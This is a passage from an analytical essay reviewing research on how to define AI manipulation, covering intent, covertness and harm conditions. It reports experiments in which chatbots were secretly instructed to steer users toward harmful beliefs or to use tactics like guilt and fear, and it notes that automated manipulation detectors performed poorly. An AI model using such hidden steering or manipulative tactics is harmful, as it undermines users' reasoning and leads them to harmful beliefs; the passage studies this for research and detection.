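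The condition is also demanding where it applies. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To meet the condition, designers would therefore have to settle in advance how the system identifies the person's goal. But a student who comes to love geometry halfway through the course might reasonably want to change that goal, even if the tutor's lessons inspired the change.

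### Adding intent

One could also count only the changes that a system brings about intentionally, instead of restricting the variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal account of intention in 2018, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) summarises and revises. In the 2018 account, an agent intends to influence a variable if its effect on that variable was part of the reason for its choice. It intends to bring about a particular *outcome* if it intends to influence the variable, its policy could produce the outcome, and the policy could produce no better outcome.

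Ward and colleagues object to the last part. Suppose a video recommender's best possible outcome is that a user falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender can't cause. But on the 2018 definition, it intends the user to "watch" only when the user falls asleep, and not when it has successfully chosen a video to keep them watching.

Their own definition starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed, so he intended to get the money. But he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

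Leaving out some conditions that deal with chance and with multiple reasons, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends its effect on $Y$ if, for some alternative policy $\hat\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

where $Y_\pi$ is the value that $Y$ takes under the original policy, and the inequality would fail without fixing $Y$. The tutor that explains has an expected reward of 0.9. A bare answer would normally earn 0.5, but it too would earn 0.9 if the student were guaranteed to understand. The tutor therefore intends the student to understand. Replacing "understand" with "be in a good mood" gives the same numbers for the flatterer.

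Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical condition as the instrumental control incentive, a path from the decision through the variable to the reward. So an engineer who has only the diagram can't use intent to rule out any variables that the incentive condition leaves in.

Once the numbers are specified, intent excludes some incentives that make no difference to what a system does, but not the ones that lead a good tutor to teach. The earlier chatbot whose explanations rarely worked and annoyed students still had an instrumental control incentive on understanding, although its best policy was to give answers without explanations. By Ward and colleagues' test, it gives such answers to avoid annoying students and doesn't intend any effect on their understanding.

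Testing a system's behaviour can reveal a difference between what training rewarded and what the system learned. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level. Training had rewarded the program for getting the coin, but getting the coin was evidently not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

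They adapt this method to language models by stating in the prompt that an outcome is guaranteed and checking whether the answer changes. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 gave advice about aspirin instead, which they take as evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. An auditor could tell a chatbot that a student already understands fractions and see whether it stops explaining them, or that the student is in an excellent mood and see whether it stops giving compliments.

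Such tests are easy to misread, however. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made the model recognise what the text was about, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

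In Ward and colleagues' version of the video recommender, intention alone doesn't separate harmful behavior from harmless behavior. Users prefer either comedy or drama, but they will watch addictive videos whatever their taste. Matching each user's taste and showing everyone addictive videos both earn the full reward, and under either policy the recommender intends people to watch. The policies differ only in how they get people to watch. Marking preferences as delicate wouldn't distinguish them either, because neither policy changes preferences in this model.

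### Eight ways to score a changing person

A more direct approach is to decide whose judgement the system should serve when a person's judgements change. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to forget that instruction and order a burger. The assistant can't obey both instructions, and it isn't obvious which one it should follow, even though nobody has manipulated her.

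They compare eight objectives, each of which gives authority to different versions of the person:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Often rewards moving them into a state where they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
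| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
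| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as authoritative | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues show that the initial-reward objective can reward changing the person, even though it seems the safest because a system can't change a judgement that someone made in the past. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but who would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, against the wishes of the person he had become.

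ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the allowed policies, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This could permit a maths tutor, as long as the student would approve of the lessons both before and after learning from them. It would rule out the system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the original Bob would prefer that the system did nothing.

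The same rule would also stop an AI personal trainer from nudging Diana to exercise. When she is tired and scrolling on her sofa, she doesn't want the nudges, but once she has exercised, she has more energy and is glad of them. Carroll and colleagues give tired Diana the same scores as the original Bob and energetic Diana the same scores as the converted Bob, and the actions change her state exactly as they change his.

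Any rule that uses only the states, the actions and the scores must treat Diana's trainer and Bob's feed the same way, even though many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone. Optimizing real-time reward over more than two steps influences both users, and ParetoUD influences neither.

A defender of structural tests could reply that the model is too simple, and that the two cases might look different if it included Diana's considered view about which of her moods should have authority. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people and include it in a reward. Their deliberately small examples prove that each objective fails in at least one case, but leave open whether one of them might work well enough for a particular product. Carroll and colleagues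 are cautiously optimistic that one could, since people generally manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

For a particular product, though, someone still has to choose which variables are off limits. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. For a maths tutor it may be fairly easy, since the designers can protect the student's mood and leave their understanding of fractions open to change. A history tutor is harder, because learning why a war began can change a student's politics. If the designers protect political beliefs, the tutor gets no credit for anything a lesson achieves by changing them. If they don't, and the student gives higher ratings to a tutor that shares their politics, the tutor has an incentive to move the student's politics toward its own.

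## Does adding a covertness condition separate manipulation from ordinary influence?

A diagram of a system's incentives shows how it could gain by changing people, but not whether those people know what it is doing. Many accounts of manipulation treat this knowledge as the main difference between manipulation and ordinary influence. The maths tutor's students expect it to change what they believe, but someone scrolling through a feed may not know that the feed exploits their reluctance to stop. A definition that required covertness as well as an incentive might therefore exclude the tutor and still cover the feed.

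### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

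Susser and colleagues start from the fact that people are influenced all the time and don't usually feel manipulated. People can take an open influence into account. For example, a shopper who knows that a salesperson earns commission can discount the praise for the more expensive sofa. Someone who doesn't notice an influence can't do this, and ends up acting for reasons they don't recognise. Susser and colleagues think this explains why people who later discover they were manipulated feel "played", whereas victims of coercion resent the limits that someone placed on their choices.

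The account also separates manipulative nudges from non-manipulative ones. A nudge is a small change to how someone presents a choice. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because shoppers can see it and it helps them think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. Susser and colleagues add that such a nudge might still be justified if it does enough good.

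*Autonomy and online manipulation* replies to an article that objects to manipulation mainly on the grounds that it undermines autonomy. The reply argues that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that online manipulation reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence.

Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. They classify influence that someone knows about as persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. But this stretches "coercion", which usually means leaving someone a single acceptable option. A user who notices an app's constant reminders, resents them and opens the app anyway hasn't assented, but could have deleted the app. Open, unwelcome influence that people are free to resist is therefore neither persuasion nor coercion.

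### Five things that can be hidden

Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. They don't say which kind of ignorance matters. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a definition of subliminal techniques that covers cases where people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works or of its effects.

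The choice can change whether a given system counts as manipulative. For example, a chatbot for practising Spanish might be trained to maximise the number of days on which learners return, and learn to stop its stories just before the end. Suppose it does this with fluent speakers too, who come back for the ending but learn nothing.

| What has to be hidden | What the learner knows | Is the influence covert? |
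|---|---|---|
| That a system is at work | They read on the first screen that the teacher is software | No |
| That it seeks to influence them | They read there that it will encourage daily practice | No |
| The means | They think each story stops because the lesson is over | Yes |
| The goal | They think everything it does is meant to teach them Spanish | Yes |
| The training reward | The company has not published it | Yes |

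If the company published the reward, the last answer would change to "no", and learners could probably guess the goal. They still might not realise why the stories stop. Publishing a reward doesn't always disclose the goal, because a trained system may pursue a different one, as the game-playing program did when it ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin.

Defenders of the condition disagree about what must be hidden. For Susser and colleagues it is the means, since they count an influence as hidden if the person isn't conscious of the strategy at the time. For Radim Belohrad, whose view is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), it is the goal, since he thinks manipulators always present intentions other than their real ones. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also stresses an undisclosed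 objective that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

### Helpful systems that nobody understands

If influence counts as covert unless people understand the means or the reward, the covertness condition excludes very little. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many AI systems may already be covert because people understand so little about how they work. The maths tutor's students, for example, know that it is software meant to teach them, but not why it set three subtraction problems before the first fraction, or what score its developers used in training. The developers may not be able to explain the subtraction problems either. Even if they published an explanation in a technical paper, few twelve-year-olds would understand it.

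Under a definition that required only an incentive and a covert means, the tutor would therefore still count as manipulative. Susser and colleagues avoid this result because their full definition also requires the influence to exploit a weakness, which a good tutor doesn't do. But then the exploitation separates the tutor from the feed, and covertness makes no difference.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, mentions the similar case of a nurse who assists in an operation without the patient noticing. This influence is hidden but not manipulative. Klenk adds that this doesn't refute defenders of the covertness condition, who usually present it as necessary for manipulation, not sufficient. The case is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to repair the bare incentive definition by adding only a covertness condition.

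Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that users can be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether a system changed them may prompt them to answer yes. Researchers could instead measure how well users understand the system, for example by asking them to predict its behaviour. But this test would not distinguish an inscrutable tutor from an inscrutable feed, because users would predict both badly.

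### Manipulation in plain view

The covertness condition can also wrongly exclude influence that the target notices. Klenk, who instead defines manipulation by the manipulator's carelessness, repeats an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. Barnhill thinks a guilt trip like this can be manipulative even if it is completely obvious to its target.

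Knowing how an influence works doesn't necessarily stop it from working. In one of Klenk's examples, an expert in targeted advertising starts seeing adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows what the marketers are doing and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. In another, a moderate Republican believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still becomes more resentful of the media and the Left.

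Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, counts flattery, nagging and emotional blackmail as ordinary forms of manipulation. But nagging is hard not to notice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a definition that requires hidden means would exclude it. Requiring a hidden goal instead would also exclude cases of nagging, since the parents of a teenager who nags for a new phone know what the teenager wants.

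An AI system could do the same. Suppose a company rewards a companion chatbot for long conversations, and the chatbot learns to answer every goodbye by telling the user how lonely it will be. The user knows that it is software, that it is trying to keep them there by making them feel guilty, and that the company trained it to prolong conversations. They stay another half hour and regret it. Nothing in the table is hidden from this user, so the chatbot would not be manipulative under a definition that requires covertness.

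Susser and colleagues reply that in most such cases the manipulator tries to hide the strategy and fails. They say we might call someone manipulative for openly tempting or guilting others, but strictly speaking that person has manipulated someone only if the target was unaware of it. Their reply fits a clumsy salesperson better than Janice's father, who doesn't try to hide what he is doing and succeeds anyway.

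Klenk finds a further problem in this reply. Suppose a car salesperson asks a buyer to imagine what their colleagues will think of the car, hoping to exploit the buyer's pride. The reply implies that if the buyer happens to see through this, the salesperson did not manipulate them. Whether manipulation occurred then depends partly on the buyer's luck, and buyers who could have noticed the tactic seem to share the blame. Klenk also worries that policymakers who took this view would educate buyers, which is often easier politically, instead of restraining sellers.

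The point about luck is weaker than the other two. Whether a lie deceives someone also depends on the listener, but it is a lie either way. One could similarly separate manipulative behaviour from its success, and Klenk is sympathetic to doing so. Manipulation would then be *attempted* hidden influence, which avoids the problem with the car buyer but not the one with Janice's father. Applying this definition to AI systems would also require testing whether the system had tried to hide anything, which would bring back the difficulties of defining intent.

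### Looser versions of the condition

A defender could treat covertness as a matter of degree, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition. A feed whose users know that software ranks the posts is less covert than a program posing as a human friend. A scale of covertness helps compare systems, but a definition also needs a cut-off and a way to weigh a system with an open goal and obscure means against one with familiar means and a secret goal. The companion chatbot that complains of loneliness would still score close to zero on the scale.

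Another option is to ask what a reasonable user could find out. Susser and colleagues use a similar test when they ask whether a person could easily become aware of the influence. A tutor could pass this test by offering a short explanation of how it chooses exercises, even if few students read it. But what is easy for an adult to find out may be hard for a child, and no user can discover a strategy that the engineers don't understand. If users only need a rough picture, such as that the tutor picks exercises that help students learn, then a feed would pass too, because most users could work out that it picks posts that keep them scrolling.

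The legal scholar Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a more promising test. He thinks an influence is manipulative if it works *only because* the person is unaware of how it works. Students can still learn from a tutor's exercises after finding out how it chooses them, so the tutor's influence doesn't depend on their ignorance. If learners stopped coming back once they understood why the chatbot's Spanish stories break off, its influence would have depended on their ignorance. Strudler does not claim that this test covers every kind of manipulation, and it does not cover guilt trips that work in the open.

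Franklin and colleagues regard covertness as a good proxy for manipulation and expect more covert influence to be more manipulative on average, but they warn that relying on covertness can backfire in cases such as guilt trips. An inspector needs a proxy only to decide where to look, so a few exceptions do little damage. But if the inspector asks whether users understand how a system works, nearly every system will fail, and the proxy will be no more helpful than the incentive test alone. Asking whether the system has an undisclosed goal should narrow the search more.

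Another possible test is whether people would object if they knew how a system was influencing them. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar test, asking users afterwards whether they approve of how the system changed them, but that change may have shaped their answer.

### What happens when people find out

Experiments can show how much an influence depends on people being unaware of it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chat interface that exposes manipulative tactics during the conversation. They recruited 488 people in the United States to ask a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money or protecting personal data. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful belief, such as that risky investments are generally a good idea.

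A control group of 250 people used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the other 238 saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels under its replies showed whether it was applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could click to see the exact phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

In the control group, belief in the harmful statement rose by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale. With the disclosures, it rose by 3.3 points, 78% less. The disclosures also made people less willing to act on the advice, but this effect (0.52 standard deviations) was smaller than the effect on how ethical they thought the chatbot was (0.85). People who could see the disclosures continued the conversation without resisting in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in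 fewer than 5%.

Much of this influence therefore seems to have depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was doing. The reduction might be smaller for open manipulation. In an earlier trial with twelve people, the chatbot's manipulation was often obvious and the disclosures added little, so Smith and colleagues made the manipulation subtler for the main experiment. They also chose belief statements that had shifted most in earlier research, so 15.3 points is a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary conversations.

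Because the interface disclosed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) comes closer to separating them. In that study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group got no disclosure, and a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its aim.

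| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---:|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to tell people this, which corresponds to the first row of the earlier table. People did respond to learning about the chatbot's aim and methods, at least in this experiment.

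Other studies of AI labels have had mixed results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that written messages about policies moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labeling the author as an AI or a human had no significant effect on the size of this shift, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source.

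Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results also raise a difficulty for Strudler's test. They instructed their chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, which sounds much more like rational persuasion than a guilt trip. Disclosing its instructions still halved its effect. If an influence is manipulative to the extent that it depends on ignorance, about half the effect of a factual argument would count as manipulation. Perhaps people were reacting to the order to conceal the aim, and would have discounted an openly partisan chatbot less. We can't tell from the experiment, because the third group saw the aim, the method and the order to conceal together.

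The other half of the effect remained, as people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points towards its position. If they accepted its arguments knowing the chatbot's purpose, Carroll and colleagues would call this persuasion, but we can't tell from a shift in opinion whether someone agreed to the influence or failed to resist it.

Neither experiment included an honest adviser with a similar disclosure. A notice that a chatbot may be manipulative could make people distrust good advice as well as bad. If students learned half as much after being told that their tutor wants to change their beliefs, a drop in influence after disclosure wouldn't distinguish tutors from manipulators.

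A warning system would also have to identify manipulation. Shen and colleagues collected conversations between 1,035 people and AI assistants, some of which had hidden aims, and applied four existing automated methods for assessing manipulation or persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. Smith and colleagues used a language model to identify tactics in conversation transcripts, but its agreement with human annotators rarely exceeded chance. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

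Smith and colleagues had the chatbot choose its tactic and hidden aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted instructions they had written themselves. A chatbot that learned from users' ratings or return visits to manipulate them would have no such instructions to disclose. Asking it for its plan might not help either, since the chatbot Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

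## Does adding a harm condition separate manipulation from ordinary influence?

A definition with a harm condition could count a system as manipulative if it has an incentive to change people and the change leaves them worse off. This would include a companion chatbot that answers every goodbye by saying how lonely it will be. The chatbot hides nothing, so a secrecy condition would miss it, but its user stays another half hour and regrets it. The harm condition would exclude the maths tutor, because students are better off for understanding fractions. It also fits what most people want from a definition, since Carroll and colleagues describe detecting and preventing *harmful* manipulation as one of the main goals of characterising manipulation.

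### Worse off than what?

Saying that a system left someone worse off means comparing what happened to them with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a formula for this comparison. Its opening example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A cautious drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same and the cautious drug kills nobody, but half of the patients killed by the risky drug, or 10% of everyone treated, would have lived without it.

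Let $a$ be what the system did, $y$ the outcome, $\bar a$ a default action and $U$ the value that the person places on an outcome. Leaving out some details about context, the harm is

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}.$$

The formula counts an outcome $y^*$ that the default action might have produced for this person only if that outcome would have been better. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Average benefit minus average harm equals the action's average utility minus the default's.

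Suppose a video feed has equal numbers of lonely and busy users, and that every user of the feed has a wellbeing of 5 out of 10. The verdict on the feed then depends on what would have replaced it (all the numbers are invented):

| Default | Lonely users' wellbeing under the default | Busy users' wellbeing under the default | Average harm from the feed | Average benefit from the feed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
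| No feed | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A rival company's feed | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The same videos in chronological order | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The feed harms every user compared with a chronological feed, but none compared with the rival's feed. Compared with no feed, it helps lonely users and harms busy ones. A randomised trial that removed the feed for half of its users would find no average effect, even though the feed harms every busy user. Measuring this kind of harm therefore requires a causal model of how individuals would have fared otherwise, as well as data on outcomes.

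Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and they say that no single default could suit every case. In one of their examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she has no obligation to give him any, the default is that he has none, so she hasn't harmed him. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that he gets the clubs, so she has harmed him by withholding them. The right default for a feed may similarly depend on what the company owes its users, which a diagram of the feed would not show.

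They regard the freedom to choose the default as a strength of the definition. They point out that asking whether a treatment is effective also requires a comparison, which people usually leave unstated because the context makes it clear. This is a good defence of the formula, but it doesn't help much in a dispute about manipulation, because the company can choose the rival's feed as the default, its critics can choose the chronological one, and both will have calculated correctly.

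One might reply that a worse competitor shouldn't excuse the company. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't, so Bob is no worse off than he would have been. To count the theft as harm, they calculate its effect along only some causal paths and ignore that it also stopped Eve. The same method would remove the rival's feed from the table.

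But they also give two cases that share the same causal model and seem to need different treatment. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which happens to prevent Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Ignoring Alice's effect on Eve implies that Alice harms Bob in both cases, which is intuitive for the theft but wrong for the shooting. So someone has to decide which consequences count before calculating harm. A company that built a mildly compulsive feed to draw teenagers away from a dangerous one might claim that its case resembles the shooting.

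In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when some alternative would have left them better off. In the feed example, the feed harms nobody if the level is 4 and everybody if it is 6, provided that the chronological feed was an available alternative. Richens and colleagues object that the right level can be hard to justify in advance. If Alice steals money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague repays him, Bob ends up with what he had at the start, so the theft counts as harmful only if the default level is higher than that.

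Richens and colleagues prove that engineers can't, in general, avoid these choices by having people give harmful outputs low ratings and training on those ratings. Their theorem covers any score calculated only from the context, the action and the outcome, which includes user feedback and learned reward models. Under mild conditions, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that a top-scoring policy becomes needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would have served the person at least as well with less harm. Retraining on the same score after the change doesn't solve the problem.

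Their alternative is to subtract a penalty for counterfactual harm from the utility the system maximises. They tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, and found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect. Unlike a drug, whose obvious default is a dose of zero, a feed has no obvious default.

### The person someone would have become

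Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a baseline for judging how recommenders change users' preferences. Ideally, they would compare a user with how that user would have turned out if they had known about everything available and chosen freely. Nobody can observe that, so they use a user who gets random recommendations instead, and call the changes in that user's preferences "natural preference shifts".

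Let $x_t$ be the item that a user picks at time $t$ from what the recommender $\pi$ shows them. Let $u_t^{\pi}$ be the user's preferences by then, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the value of the item to someone who has those preferences. The distance from natural development is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right].$$

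It is large when users like what they pick but wouldn't have liked it if the recommender had left them alone.

The 2022 paper tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their preferences moved towards certain values. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning herded users towards one such value. Its choices scored 7.49 by the preferences that users ended up with, but −1.09 by their natural ones. The researchers then added two terms to the reward, one for how well the choices suited users' natural preferences and one for how well they suited their initial preferences. This changed the scores to 5.28 and 4.57. The recommender lost some engagement but mostly chose things that the unaltered users would also have liked. The researchers had designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would lead to manipulation, and they don't claim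 that the results would carry over to real users.

They treat a large distance as a reason to investigate, and they warn that their method will penalise some safe systems. One such system might be a video service that gets people interested in geometry. After a month, its users enjoy lectures that would have bored them if they had watched random videos instead, so $D$ is large. The measure therefore has its own version of the overgeneration problem.

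Using the word "natural" also involves some implicit value judgements, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 paper on manipulation. Without the recommender, users might have become more polarised or moved to the left or the right, in which case a feed that kept them moderate would look suspicious. Carroll and colleagues also ask whether the absence of a recommender means random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

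Random posts aren't neutral either. They come from whatever people have uploaded, so a small group that posts a thousand times a day would strongly influence what counts as natural. In the 2022 simulation, random recommendations also moved users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

### Helpful manipulation and honest harm

Even with an agreed baseline, bad outcomes are a poor guide to manipulation. Suppose a news app is rewarded for return visits and reports accurately on a war. Its readers come back because they want to know what is happening, but they sleep badly. The app has an incentive to keep them informed and worried, and on most baselines it leaves them worse off. A definition of manipulation as an incentive plus a bad outcome would count this app as manipulative, even though it gave readers only accurate news that they asked for.

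Suppose a health app falsely tells smokers that their cough recordings show early lung damage, and many quit and live longer. They are better off than they would be without the app, so the app would not be manipulative under a definition that requires a bad outcome. Opt-out organ donation, which relies on people's inertia, raises a milder version of the problem.

A defender of the harm condition could accept this result and say that nobody needs protection from influence that does them good. This policy is coherent, but it gives up on defining manipulation and regulates harmful influence instead. The harm condition also makes the verdict depend on luck. If the lie about lung damage helps 90 smokers and drives 10 into despair, the app has manipulated only those 10, although it told all 100 the same thing for the same reason.

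The obvious repair is to count the way someone is influenced as a harm in itself, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm. They hold that manipulation always causes process harm by subverting its target's reasoning, so they use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. By this standard, the lung-damage app counts as manipulative but the news app doesn't.

A harm condition based on process harm can't help anyone identify manipulation, because one must already know whether an influence subverted the person's reasoning to know whether it involved process harm, and that was the original question. The condition may also add little. Carroll and colleagues read the three causes in Kenton and colleagues' definition (bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state and a threatened penalty) as specific notions of harm. If they are right, that definition already has a harm condition,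 and it still covers jokes and plot twists.

One way to avoid the circularity is to list the harmful tactics. For their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight with the help of outside experts: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. An auditor can look for these without a theory of manipulation, but applying the definitions still takes judgement. An appeal to fear must stir up "excessive" emotion by exaggerating or inventing a danger, and maligning includes laying blame "unfairly". An auditor reading a warning about climate change or immigration has to decide how much fear the facts justify.

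### Do manipulative tactics change more minds?

Akbulut and colleagues used this list in the largest study discussed so far, with 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). In each country they ran separate experiments on public policy, finance and health. Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to show, for example, how much they supported a policy, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They then learned more about the topic and answered again.

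About a third of the participants learned by turning over cards with written arguments. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side. Under "explicit steering", its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", the instructions gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the person or make things up. The cards also favoured one side.

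The table shows how many people changed sides, among those who initially opposed the position that the cards or the model argued for. The percentages come from the study's counts.

| Topic | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Some people also acted on their new views. When offered a petition about the policy, 34% of those who had read the cards agreed to sign, compared with 39% and 40% in the two groups that had talked to the model. In the finance experiments, the model made people more likely to stake part of a real bonus on their chosen strategy, but in the health experiments it had no significant effect on what people did.

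A second language model searched the policy conversations for the eight tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate (explicit steering) and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal (non-explicit steering). If the tactics were spread randomly over the replies, about 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one under explicit steering, compared with 37% under non-explicit steering. Yet the shares of people who changed sides did not differ significantly, at 49% under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering.

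In the health experiments, orders to manipulate did raise the share of people who changed sides, and in the finance experiments they made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held. But Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so the study doesn't show whether the tactics caused these changes.

People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Their beliefs were more likely to move toward its position when it maligned an out-group or made them doubt their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict how much it changes people, so evaluators should measure the two separately. The model may have appealed to fear and guilt when people were already resisting, so the correlations don't show that these appeals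 backfire.

The counts of tactics are also less certain than they look. On a set of clear examples, the searching model agreed with expert labels 94.8% of the time. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time. In a small sample of the borderline cases, the experts agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance, and with the ordinary raters slightly less often than chance.

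The study has its own baseline problem. In the health experiments, slightly fewer people changed sides after talking to the model given only a goal than after reading the cards. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews from other users. Compared with weaker cards, the same conversations might have looked influential. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, so a test of harm in one country may be a poor guide to harm in another.

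These results mean that if a definition requires both a manipulative process and a harmful outcome, finding both in one conversation isn't enough to show manipulation. A model might appeal to a user's fear in its second reply and give a sound argument in its fourth, after which the user changes their mind and loses money. Under the definition, the appeal to fear must have led to the loss, and neither counting tactics nor measuring beliefs shows whether it did.

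A definition that requires only one of the two has a different problem. Akbulut and colleagues used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for bad outcomes, because causing real harm would have been unethical. They call this measure *persuasive* efficacy, since some people may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument. If such changes were enough to show manipulation, all effective teaching would count as manipulation.

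### The European Union's test

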